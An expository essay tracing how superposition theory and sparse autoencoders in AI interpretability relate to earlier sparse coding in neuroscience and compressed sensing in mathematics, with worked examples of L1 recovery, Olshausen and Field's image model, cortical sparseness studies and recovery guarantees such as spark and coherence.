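# Sparse coding and compressed sensing as sources of superposition theory and sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability

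## The problem of reading a network's neurons, and what counts as a borrowed idea

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by splitting it into parts that a person can understand one at a time. Two ideas have shaped much of the field since 2022. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and the sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating those properties.

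Superposition theory and sparse autoencoders both resemble older work in other fields. In the 1990s neuroscientists described images as sums of a few elements from a large set, and called this sparse coding. In the 2000s mathematicians and engineers developed compressed sensing, a theory of when one can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of measurements. Telling whether the newer ideas came from the older ones or only resemble them takes both mathematics and history.

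### Neurons and activation vectors

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. A layer's activations for one input form a list called the activation vector, x. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and every layer produces a new activation vector for every token. If a layer has m neurons, x has m entries, and one can picture it as an arrow in m-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

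The obvious way to interpret a layer is to collect the inputs that activate each neuron most and ask what those inputs have in common. This works for some neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in an image classifier that cleanly detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined a deliberately small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a page from a server) and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Its activity is a poor guide to what the network is doing, since the network could be processing a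 bibliography or a Korean sentence.

The neuron may be the wrong unit, so interpretability researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in activation space. A direction assigns each neuron a fixed weight, which can be positive or negative. In the same small model, Bricken and colleagues found a direction for Arabic script. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but for 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and for 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single one of the 512 neurons represents Arabic script, so inspecting them separately would have missed the feature. The direction gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

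### The equation x ≈ Df

If features are directions, then an activation vector is a sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. In symbols:

x ≈ Df, which is short for x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The activation vector x has m entries. D is the dictionary, a table of numbers with m rows and n columns. Each column d is an atom, one direction in activation space. The list f has n entries, one per atom, each giving the amount of that atom in the sum. The sign ≈ allows for a remainder that the sum does not capture. Bricken and colleagues also add a constant vector to the right-hand side, but leaving it out changes nothing important here.

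Two conditions make this a hypothesis rather than just notation. The first is that the list f is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. A given token may be Arabic script or part of a DNA sequence, but most tokens are neither, and most other properties a text could have are also absent from most tokens. The second is that D may have more columns than rows, in which case it is overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms for their 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 atoms most closely.

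The drawback of overcompleteness is that the same activation vector can be rebuilt from the atoms in more than one way. Suppose there are two neurons and three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (3, 4). Three units of the first atom and four of the second rebuild it exactly, so f = (3, 4, 0) is a solution. Five units of the third atom also rebuild it, which gives f = (0, 0, 5), and so does the mixture f = (1.5, 2, 2.5). There are infinitely many other solutions, and the equation alone doesn't determine which to choose. Choosing the sparsest gives (0, 0, 5), which uses one atom while all the others use two or three.

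Searching directly for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries becomes hopeless as dictionaries grow, because the number of combinations to try explodes. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, a cost equal to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of f. In the example it comes to 7 for (3, 4, 0), to 6 for the mixture and to 5 for (0, 0, 5), and no other exact solution costs less than 5. A penalty on the squares of the entries would have picked the mixture, which uses every atom. In practice one minimises two costs together,

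‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction, the right-hand term is the L1 penalty, and the number λ sets how much error one will accept for a sparser f. The L1 penalty does not always find the sparsest solution. Much of the theory of compressed sensing concerns the conditions under which it does.

Compressed sensing and dictionary learning use the same equation, but compressed sensing starts with D known and solves only for f, while dictionary learning has to find D and f together from a large collection of vectors x. Elhage and colleagues note that this harder problem is called sparse coding in neuroscience, dictionary learning in computer science, and sparse frame design in mathematics. The different names make the history harder to trace, and they presumably made earlier work harder to find.

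In these terms, superposition means representing more features (n) than there are dimensions (m), so the features' directions have to overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to it. According to the hypothesis, a network can tolerate this if features are sparse enough that few are active at once. Researchers estimate D and f by training a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, on many activation vectors. It passes each vector through a wide layer of units called latents, only a few of which are active, and rebuilds the vector from those few.

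Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but it is not the only possible explanation. Suppose two features are represented in two neurons along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although there are as many dimensions as features and the features do not interfere. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by the feature directions rather than by the behaviour of neurons. Its definition also requires that some decoder can read each feature back to within a stated error.

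### Three ways for a new idea to resemble an old one

Researchers in the field acknowledge the resemblance to the older work. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and called it very closely related to compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues described their version of x ≈ Df as a factorisation commonly used in dictionary learning. Shi and colleagues wrote that sparse coding and compressed sensing "study the same question". These remarks leave open how the resemblance came about. An author who writes "closely related" may have started from the older theory or come across it when the work was nearly finished.

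A borrowed idea is one that later researchers knew and used in developing their own. Researchers who had heard a lecture on compressed sensing but never drew on it would not have borrowed from it.

Reinvention means that later authors faced essentially the same problem as earlier ones and worked out again what they could have looked up in print. The sociologist Robert Merton described the pattern in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). A published finding may go unnoticed in a very large literature until somebody else makes it again. Merton did not consider this a sign of incompetence, or always a waste, because a discovery that several people make is more likely to be noticed.

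Two lines of work can also be related more loosely, by sharing mathematics without any contact. They ask different questions that happen to have the same form, so the same formal object turns up in both. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* defines a quantity, feature dimensionality, for the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1, while two equally strong features that point in opposite directions along one axis score a half each. The paper observes that the scores add up to the number of dimensions when the features pack together efficiently, but gives no general reason. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, supplied one in a comment published with the paper. Feature dimensionality is closely related to the leverage score from numerical linear algebra, which measures how much a single row contributes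 to a matrix and helps to decide which rows to keep when approximating a large matrix by a smaller one. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, and the two quantities roughly coincide when the feature directions are evenly spread.

This seems better described as shared mathematics than as reinvention, though the line between them is not sharp. The two definitions agree only in a special case, and researchers who sampled rows from matrices were not studying how a network allocates its dimensions. Still, the fact about the sum was already available, so a strict judge could call this a reinvention.

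### Why likeness is not enough

Two fields can both minimise ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ without one having borrowed it from the other, so a claim of borrowing needs historical evidence as well as matching equations.

The history of science counts against this inference. Merton wrote of thousands of cases in which scientists working independently made similar discoveries, some almost at the same time and some years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton noted that people had repeatedly observed how common such cases are, over centuries, and that this repetition itself supported the hypothesis. He argued that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people turn to the problem. Linear algebra is about as widely shared as any tool in science, and anyone who uses it to describe a vector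 as a sum of a few directions out of many will write x ≈ Df.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed a test for literary borrowing that also suits science, in a passage of *Verbal Behavior* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reposted in 2025. Finding a similar passage in a book the author might have read is not enough; one must also show that the writing "is not probable for other reasons". A likeness is therefore stronger evidence of borrowing when it was less likely to arise without contact. An odd eleven-word line shared by two poets suggests borrowing, but a least-squares term shared by two engineers does not, because the problem more or less requires it. In mathematics, borrowing is better shown by likenesses that the problem does not require, such as an eccentric symbol, an unexplained constant or a repeated mistake.

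### Evidence of descent

Dates are the simplest evidence, but they can only rule out borrowing, because an idea cannot come from a later one. The decades between sparse coding and superposition show only that there was time to borrow. Papers on the web can also be revised after their publication date. *Toy Models of Superposition* is dated 14 September 2022, but its text now discusses follow-up work that it inspired and mentions connections to earlier research that readers brought up after publication. A reference in the current text therefore does not prove that the authors had read the cited work when they did their own.

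A bare citation of a classic paper on sparse coding is weak evidence that anybody built on it. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors from many fields about 17,154 references in their own papers. The authors reported that 54% of these had a minor or very minor influence on their research choices, where "minor" meant something like an added sentence in the discussion. They had learned of about 42% of the references only after the early stage of the project. More heavily cited works were more likely to have had a major influence, but the estimated chance was still only 20.6% for a work with 10,000 citations, compared with 6.2% for a work with one. These figures rely on authors' recollections of papers from 2015, and interpretability researchers may have different citation habits.

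A citation's place in a paper helps show whether an idea was borrowed. Elhage and colleagues have a long section on related work, and a reference there may only note a resemblance. But they also cite a paper by Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao where they choose how their toy networks should read features back, and they give "our intuition from compressed sensing" as part of the reason. This counts as borrowing because the older idea influenced a design decision.

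A missing citation also proves little. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, compared biogeography articles with the earlier work they drew on and found that most of the influence went uncited. Standard tools are especially likely to go uncited. For example, a researcher who learned the L1 penalty in a statistics course may see no need to cite its origin.

Acknowledgements and personal contacts can fill some of these gaps if one pays attention to their timing. Elhage and colleagues thank three academics, Alex Dimakis, Piotr Indyk and Dan Yamins, for discussing "these results" and for advice on how they might connect to their own areas. The wording suggests that there were already results when these specialists were consulted. The same acknowledgements thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing out "related work we originally missed". This is very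 direct evidence against borrowing, although the acknowledgements do not say which works had been missed. Bricken was the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity* a year later, so this contact may well have been a source for that paper, even though it came too late to be one for the earlier paper.

Authors' own accounts of where their ideas came from are the most informative evidence, but also the most exposed to vanity. Merton's rule of thumb was that a biography that says a scientist cared nothing for priority will describe a priority dispute within a few pages. Harvey Cushing, for example, called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, but some twenty pages later, the book containing that remark includes a letter in which Halsted insists that he anticipated a rival's work by about six years. An author's admission of having overlooked something deserves more trust than a claim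 to originality, because it goes against the author's interest.

It also matters which ideas a statement covers. Bricken and colleagues report that they tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms before settling on a sparse autoencoder. This establishes that they borrowed the problem and those algorithms in 2023, but not where the superposition hypothesis came from in 2022 or whether the autoencoder itself was based on an earlier design.

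## Sparse coding as a theory of how the brain represents images

Sparse coding began as a theory of how many neurons in an animal's visual system should be active when it looks at a natural scene, and what each neuron should represent. By the late 1960s, physiologists knew that many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to a bar or an edge at a particular orientation in one small part of the visual field. These neurons are called simple cells, and the pattern of light and dark that drives a cell is called its receptive field. Cataloguing receptive fields did not explain why V1 has cells of this kind rather than some other.

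In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), the physiologist Horace Barlow had already compared his field to someone who examines a bird's wing in detail without knowing that birds fly. Drawing on information theory, he proposed that sensory neurons recode their messages to take advantage of redundancy in natural stimuli, where some parts of a scene are predictable from others.

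### Local, dense and sparse codes

Neural codes differ in the fraction of neurons active at any one time. In a local code, each item has its own neuron. In a dense code, about half the neurons are active for each item, and only the whole pattern identifies it. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) describes a sparse code as a compromise between the two, in which a relatively small subset of neurons represents each item.

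Suppose ten neurons, each either active or silent, have to represent a set of objects.

| Code | Active neurons per object | Objects it can represent | Other objects sharing no neuron with a given one | Pairs of objects that fit the activity when two non-overlapping objects appear together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 10 | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| Sparse | 2 | 45 | 28 of 44 | 3 |
| Dense | 5 | 252 | 1 of 251 | 126 |

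The following example explains the right-hand column. If neurons 1 and 2 represent a cup and neurons 3 and 4 a spoon, then seeing both activates all four. But an object coded by neurons 1 and 3 seen with one coded by 2 and 4 would activate the same four, as would an object coded by 1 and 4 seen with one coded by 2 and 3. Földiák calls these absent objects "ghost" items. The dense code produces so many of them that it can effectively represent only one object at a time.

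The sparse code's capacity looks modest here, but it grows very quickly with the number of neurons. A thousand neurons with ten active have about 2.6 × 10²³ possible patterns. A dense code has even more, but Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that the brain would leave most of that capacity unused, because allowing for every moment in a lifetime takes only about 40 extra neurons.

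Sparse codes are also easier for other neurons to read. A neuron receives input from only a tiny fraction of the others and, to a first approximation, adds up that input and compares the total with a threshold. Such a simple device can learn more of the associations an animal might need when its input is sparse. Sparse codes can also improve associative memory, which stores a pattern by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. Sparse patterns tend to share few active neurons, so storing one does little damage to the others. However, this advantage depends on the network. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, claimed it only for some networks and used simple formal models to examine how generally it holds. Finally, a sparse code saves energy because it needs fewer nerve impulses.

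Barlow and the psychologist Fred Attneave originally argued that the brain removes redundancy so that it can carry the same information with less capacity. Barlow withdrew the argument about capacity in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001). The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while V1 alone has about a billion neurons, so the cortex does not seem to be trying to use few neurons. Compression would also produce a dense code, which makes it hard to learn how often something occurs. An animal counting tigers needs some neuron that is active for tigers and for little else. Ten binary neurons can distinguish 1,024 states, but in the simpler of two models that Barlow cites, counting those states reliably takes roughly 1,024 neurons. Barlow still held that the brain must discover the statistical structure of its input, and argued that it should make that structure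 explicit rather than remove it.

The critical review *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* disputes what it describes as a near-consensus that sparse coding has only benefits. Its main objection is that sparse codes generalise less well, because similar situations may activate different neurons, in which case nothing learned in one carries over to the other. It also argues that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the fast learning and large memory that theorists had credited to sparseness alone. Földiák rates the generalisation of sparse codes as good, but he agrees that it takes place only between overlapping patterns.

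### Learning atoms from natural images

Arguments about capacity and energy don't explain why simple cells respond to edges. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University's psychology department, connected sparse coding to these cells. Field had suggested in earlier work that filters shaped like simple-cell receptive fields give sparse responses to natural images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) instead required only that a code be accurate and sparse, and used an algorithm to find the filters.

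Several earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. When applied to patches of natural images, it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly don't resemble the patterns that any known cortical cell responds to. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but lines and edges involve relationships among at least three. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996). An image synthesised to match the picture's pairwise statistics lost the lines, while one synthesised from the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks kept them.

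Their own model is the equation x ≈ Df, with x now a list of the pixel values in a patch. They called the atoms basis functions and described the sum as a "linear superposition", which is simply the mathematician's term for a weighted sum. The superposition hypothesis in interpretability says something stronger, that there are more features than dimensions, so the shared word is no evidence of borrowing. The cost they minimised was

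‖x − Df‖² + λ Σᵢ S(fᵢ/σ)

This has the same form as the cost function in the previous section, with a general penalty S in place of the L1 penalty. The number σ sets the scale on which a weight counts as large. Olshausen and Field tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) for S. The first is the L1 penalty, apart from the scaling. All three gave qualitatively similar results, and the *Nature* paper shows the filters learned with log(1 + u²).

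With σ set to 1, the logarithmic penalty is about 3.3 for the weights (5, 0) and 5.1 for (3, 4), so it favours putting all the activity in one unit. A penalty on squares would not distinguish the two, because the squares add up to 25 in both cases.

The same formula also has a statistical interpretation, which Olshausen and Field credited to George Harpur. Minimising the cost amounts to finding the most probable weights for a patch, given a prior belief that each weight is usually near zero and occasionally large. The penalty S encodes this assumption about what causes images, and the choice of S fixes the shape of the prior. Choosing |u| corresponds to an exponential distribution, and log(1 + u²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails.

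Both D and f are unknown, so the algorithm alternates between them. It starts from random atoms. For each patch it holds the atoms fixed and adjusts the weights until the cost has almost stopped changing (in the published run, by less than 1%). It then compares the reconstruction with the patch and changes every atom slightly, in proportion to the average of

(x − Df) fᵢ

over a batch of 100 patches. If an atom tends to have a positive weight when the reconstruction is too dark on the left, the atom becomes a little brighter on the left. The algorithm also keeps adjusting the length of each atom so that all the weights have the same variance. Without some such control, longer atoms and smaller weights would reduce the penalty while leaving the reconstruction exactly as it was.

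Olshausen and Field used ten 512 × 512 pixel images of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first filtered the images, because coarse variations in brightness account for most of the variance in natural scenes and would otherwise have dominated the error term. They then trained 192 atoms on 16 × 16 pixel patches. The atoms settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches. A smaller run in the companion paper used 144 atoms for 12 × 12 patches. Neither dictionary had more atoms than its patches had pixels, although the filtering had also removed the finest detail, which reduced the number of dimensions that mattered.

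Nearly all the resulting atoms were small oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and to a limited range of widths. The exceptions were a few coarse patterns that covered more of the patch. The atoms' average bandwidth, the range of spatial frequencies to which a filter responds, was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for recorded simple cells. The atoms were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the cells were roughly twice as long as wide. Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar", which seems fair for bandwidth and a little generous for shape. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

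They also ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known components: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping striped patches. It recovered the components in each case. This was an important check because nobody knows the right components for natural images in advance.

### Why more atoms, and how units compete

Olshausen and Field (1997) studied overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Anatomy is one reason to consider them. If each neuron in V1 corresponds to an atom, Barlow's figures imply hundreds of atoms for each fibre in the optic nerve. A larger dictionary is also more likely to contain an atom close to any given piece of an image, so it can describe that piece with fewer atoms.

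The price, again, is that many combinations of atoms fit the same image. In this model the units settle the choice by competing. In the network version of the algorithm, each weight changes at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ fⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(fᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ measures how well atom i matches the image, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much atoms i and j overlap. The rightmost term, where S′ is the slope of S, pushes the unit's own activity towards zero. The image therefore excites a unit, while every active unit with a similar atom inhibits it.

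The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the effect. The atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (3, 4). Matching each atom against the input gives 3, 4 and 5, so all three units are excited. When the third unit reaches 5, it inhibits the first by 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the second by 0.8 × 5 = 4, which exactly cancels their excitation. With a small L1 penalty, the network settles with the third unit just below 5 and the other two at zero. Statisticians call this explaining away, meaning that one cause accounts for the evidence and the alternatives lose their support.

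If the input changes to (3, 0), the first unit responds at nearly 3 and silences the third. Adding (0, 4) restores the input (3, 4) and switches the first unit off, even though (0, 4) does not overlap with the first unit's atom. A fixed filter followed by a sum could not produce this behavior.

Olshausen and Field proposed that such competition might explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists had found in simple cells. Competition also makes a unit's receptive field differ from its atom, because the atom is what the unit contributes to the reconstruction, while the stimuli that make the unit respond depend on the competing units too. When Olshausen and Field mapped their 1996 units with single spots of light, as a physiologist would, the receptive fields resembled the atoms but were somewhat smaller.

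### How sparse is the visual cortex?

The resemblance between atoms and simple cells was the first confirmation of the theory, but it is indirect. The theory also predicts that few V1 neurons are active at once, which for a long time nobody could measure properly. Recording one neuron at a time shows how selective that neuron is across many images (lifetime sparseness), but the prediction is about how many neurons respond to one image (population sparseness). Researchers had to infer population sparseness from lifetime sparseness.

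The recordings also sampled both neurons and images poorly. Földiák pointed out that an experimenter who cannot find a stimulus for a neuron moves on to another, so the most selective cells tend to go unrecorded. A neuron that responds to only one picture in a small set might also respond to many that nobody tried. The first bias makes neurons seem less selective than they are and the second makes them seem more selective, and it is not obvious which is larger.

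Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, avoided much of this by imaging nearly all the neurons in a small area of layer two of V1. They showed 2,250 natural images to two awake macaques and recorded 1,225 neurons in the first and 982 in the second. On average, only about six neurons in the first monkey and four in the second, roughly 0.5% of those recorded, responded to an image at more than half their peak level. Most of the neurons responded strongly to at least one image, so they were not inactive.

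The 0.5% figure depends partly on the size of the image set. A neuron's peak is its largest response to any image in the set, and adding images can raise this peak but not lower it, which makes strong responses rarer. Weaker responses also carried information. Using the whole population, a decoder identified the image 54% of the time in one monkey and 38% in the other, compared with 0.04% for guessing. Using only the strongest 0.5% of responses, it scored 28% and 21%. A few cells therefore provided a great deal of information, but to get within 1% of full performance the decoder needed the top 40% of responses in one monkey and the top 30% in the other.

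Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, raised a different worry. If the same five neurons in a population of 100 were always active and the other 95 always quiet, the distribution of activity would look sparse for every image but would not show which image was present. They therefore measured how strongly a population's responses to different images correlate, which should be about 0 for genuine sparse coding. In 15 data sets from seven areas of macaque cortex, including V1, they found values between 0.59 and 0.98.

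This is a serious problem for studies that inferred sparse coding from the shape of the distribution alone. It is less serious for Tang and colleagues, who compared each neuron's responses with its own peak. A neuron that was always highly active would exceed half its peak on nearly every image, but their average neuron did so on fewer than 0.5% of images. They also measured changes from a baseline, and according to a model by Lehky and colleagues, much of the correlation comes from differences in spontaneous activity between neurons. Both results could therefore be correct, because the cortex may have a steady background of activity that differs between neurons, with a sparse signal on top. This leaves open whether downstream neurons can filter out the background.

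A third test concerned development. If the visual system learns a sparse code from experience, its activity would be expected to become sparser as an animal grows up. Pietro Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in young ferrets watching natural films and found that activity became less sparse as the animals grew. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied with simulations in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. Their network of spiking neurons learned filters like those of macaque simple cells, and its activity could become more or less sparse during learning, depending on its initial firing thresholds and inhibition. Activity in Olshausen and Field's original program could also become more or less sparse, depending only on the size of the initial random atoms.

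The reply reconciles the theory with the ferret data, but if a sparse coding model can become either more or less sparse as it learns, then neither change is evidence for the theory. Zylberberg and DeWeese also acknowledge that some experimenters have found dense activity in visual cortex, and that nobody has settled how sparse activity must be to count as sparse. They consider it more favourable to the theory that responses in V1 become sparser when a stimulus covers more of the visual field. Competition would produce this, since a larger image activates more units that can inhibit one another, but other kinds of inhibition could too.

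### Do other objectives give the same filters?

Even a perfect match between atoms and simple cells would not show that V1 maximises sparseness, because something else might produce the same atoms. For example, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski had developed an algorithm for independent component analysis, which makes the outputs of a set of filters as statistically independent as possible. The algorithm also produces edge-like filters when applied to natural images.

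In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field counted Bell and Sejnowski's work as a replication, and conjectured that any code with independent outputs for natural images would also be sparse. Foldiak and Endres partly support this view, noting that the two methods are formally equivalent under certain conditions. Independence and sparseness may therefore be descriptions of much the same goal, but this also means that we cannot tell from the filters which of the two the brain optimizes, if it optimizes either.

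The filters may reflect the structure of photographs more than the workings of the brain. Olshausen and Field wrote that their result should not be surprising, because natural images contain localised, oriented structure. Any method sensitive to more than pairwise correlations has a chance of finding it. They concluded that accuracy and sparseness together are *sufficient* to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells, and their experiment supports no stronger conclusion. They left other properties unexplained, such as some cells' preference for one direction of movement, and said that the strongly non-linear neurons at later stages of vision remained a challenge.

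### What a neuron stands for

In this theory, x is the image and f is the list of the neurons' activities. Each neuron has its own atom, and its activity is the amount of that atom in the image. When a neuron fires, its atom is part of the best available description of the image. Interpretability researchers later put the neurons' activity on the other side of the equation, as x.

This goes well beyond saying that few neurons are active. Földiák describes a hypothetical code that assigns each object a small random subset of neurons. The code could be very sparse, but no neuron would stand for anything, and similar objects would not have similar codes. Barlow had proposed in 1972 that the units of the neural code represent meaningful features of the world, and Földiák considers this more important than sparseness itself. Földiák and Endres connect sparseness to meaningful features by assuming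 that an image, despite its millions of pixels, has relatively few causes, such as the objects in it and their positions. If so, they argue, looking for a sparse description is a useful heuristic for finding those causes.

Recordings from higher visual areas give this idea some support, because neurons there respond to faces, hands and complex shapes. But Keiji Tanaka and colleagues looked for the simplest pattern that would fully excite a neuron in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and found that other features in view could disrupt the neuron's response to it. Földiák, who reports this finding, took it as evidence against a visual alphabet in which each cell reliably signals its own letter. The finding is less of a problem for Olshausen and Field's version of the theory, in which a unit can stop responding while its preferred pattern is still present, because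 another unit accounts for the image better.

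## Compressed sensing and dictionary learning: when a sparse vector can be recovered

Olshausen and Field showed that their algorithm found the true components of their artificial images, but they did not prove that it had to. Over the following decade, mathematicians and signal-processing researchers worked out when data has only one sparse description and when a practical algorithm will find it. Much of this work concerned the easier problem of finding the weights f when the dictionary D is known.

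One practical motive was to take fewer measurements. A digital camera records every pixel of a scene, and compression software then discards most of that data. Compressed sensing instead takes a few measurements, each a weighted sum of all the pixels, and then uses a known dictionary in which images are sparse to work out the sparse weights. The measurements take the place of x, and each atom of D becomes the list of measurements that one component of the image would produce.

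David Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* showed that for certain natural classes of images with N pixels, the number of measurements only needs to grow in proportion to N^(1/4) · (log N)^(5/2). Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, describe a medical application by Michael Lustig and coworkers at Stanford, who filmed a beating heart with a magnetic resonance scanner. Lustig's group solved for seven times as many unknowns as equations and obtained 25 frames per second, where classical sampling theory allowed at most 3.6.

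### One sparse solution among infinitely many

Take three atoms in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and the data (1, 1). There are two equations and three unknowns, and for any number t the weights

f = (1 − t/√2, 1 − t/√2, t)

rebuild the data exactly. Setting t = 0 gives (1, 1, 0), which has an L1 cost of 2. Setting t = √2 gives (0, 0, √2), which has an L1 cost of about 1.41. The cost falls steadily from one to the other, and every solution outside that range costs more than the nearer of the two, so minimising L1 again picks the solution with one atom. Since each atom has length 1, the L1 cost is the length of a path from the origin to the data that follows the atoms in turn. The diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides.

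The result depends on the lengths of the atoms. If the diagonal atom were only (0.4, 0.4), it would need a weight of 2.5, and minimising L1 would favour (1, 1, 0). Researchers therefore scale the atoms to equal length or adjust the penalty to compensate.

In two dimensions, one can see that no other single atom would work. For larger problems, Bruckstein and colleagues describe a general test from Donoho and Michael Elad. It uses the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that they sum to zero under some set of nonzero weights. The spark in the example is 3, because no two atoms cancel but all three do: (1, 0) + (0, 1) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = 0. A solution with fewer nonzero weights than half the spark is the unique sparsest solution.

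To prove this, suppose that two different weight vectors f and g both rebuild x. Then D(f − g) = 0, so the weights f − g make a set of atoms cancel, and f − g must have at least spark(D) nonzero entries. Since f − g can't have more nonzero entries than f and g combined, f and g together must also have at least spark(D). If f has fewer than half that many, g must have more than half.

Half the spark is 1.5 in the example, so the test covers only solutions with one atom. Suppose the data came from the weights (1, 2, 0), which produce (1, 2). The weights (0, 1, √2) produce the same data with an L1 norm of 2.41 instead of 3. Minimising the L1 norm would therefore return the wrong weights, and no one could detect the mistake from the data alone.

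Larger dictionaries can do much better. If the entries of D are random numbers from a bell curve, the spark is almost certainly m + 1, the highest possible value, so any solution with at most m/2 nonzero weights is unique. In principle, 40 random measurements determine 20 nonzero weights among 10,000. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, the spark had appeared earlier in psychometrics as the Kruskal rank, and coding theorists use the same quantity to compute how far apart the words of an error-correcting code are.

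### Why exact search is hopeless

Knowing that the sparsest solution is unique does not help in finding it. An exhaustive search over 10,000 atoms would have to try about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of 20.

There is probably no efficient algorithm that finds the sparsest f in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. Such an algorithm would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. For example, suppose we have 30 people and a list of permitted three-person teams, and we want to know whether we can choose teams so that everybody belongs to exactly one. We can represent each team as an atom with 30 entries, 1 for each member and 0 for everybody else, and let x consist of thirty 1s. Each atom covers three entries, so rebuilding x takes at least ten atoms, and ten are enough only if the chosen teams do not overlap. A method that always finds the sparsest f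 would therefore solve the team puzzle, which is itself NP-hard.

This is a worst-case result, so the sparsest solution might still be easy to find when it is sparse enough and the atoms differ enough from one another.

### Matching pursuit and basis pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds a solution one atom at a time. At each step it selects the atom that best matches the residual, which is the data minus the current fit and starts as the data itself. It then refits the weights of all the selected atoms together, which plain matching pursuit does not do, and updates the residual. It stops when the residual is negligible. For the data (1, 1) in the example, the three matches are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the algorithm selects the diagonal atom, which leaves no residual, and stops after one step.

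The algorithm never removes an atom it has selected, so a bad early choice can lead it to use more atoms than necessary. Bruckstein and colleagues mention cases in which a few atoms would suffice but the algorithm ends up using m. They also note that different fields have reinvented this family of algorithms. Statisticians had been using it since at least the 1960s under the name forward stepwise regression.

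Basis pursuit instead minimises ‖f‖₁ over all weights f that satisfy x = Df. This is a linear programming problem, so standard software can find the global minimum. If the data are noisy, one minimises the cost ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Tropp, in *Greed is Good*, gave a sufficient condition for both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit to find the sparsest solution. A simple version uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two atoms, which is the absolute value of their inner product when both have length 1. Both algorithms succeed whenever the number k of nonzero weights satisfies

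k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For matching pursuit, the condition follows from a short argument. Let a be the size of the largest weight. The atom with that weight matches the data by at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can reduce the match by at most μa. An atom that is absent from the data can match it by at most kμa, which happens if all the overlaps add up. The algorithm is therefore certain to choose an active atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ is larger than kμ, which rearranges to the condition. The residual is again a sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies to every later step.

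Noise generally prevents exact recovery of the weights, but their error stays in proportion to the noise. The proof for basis pursuit needs k to be about half as large as without noise. Matching pursuit also identifies the right atoms if the smallest nonzero weight is large enough compared with the noise.

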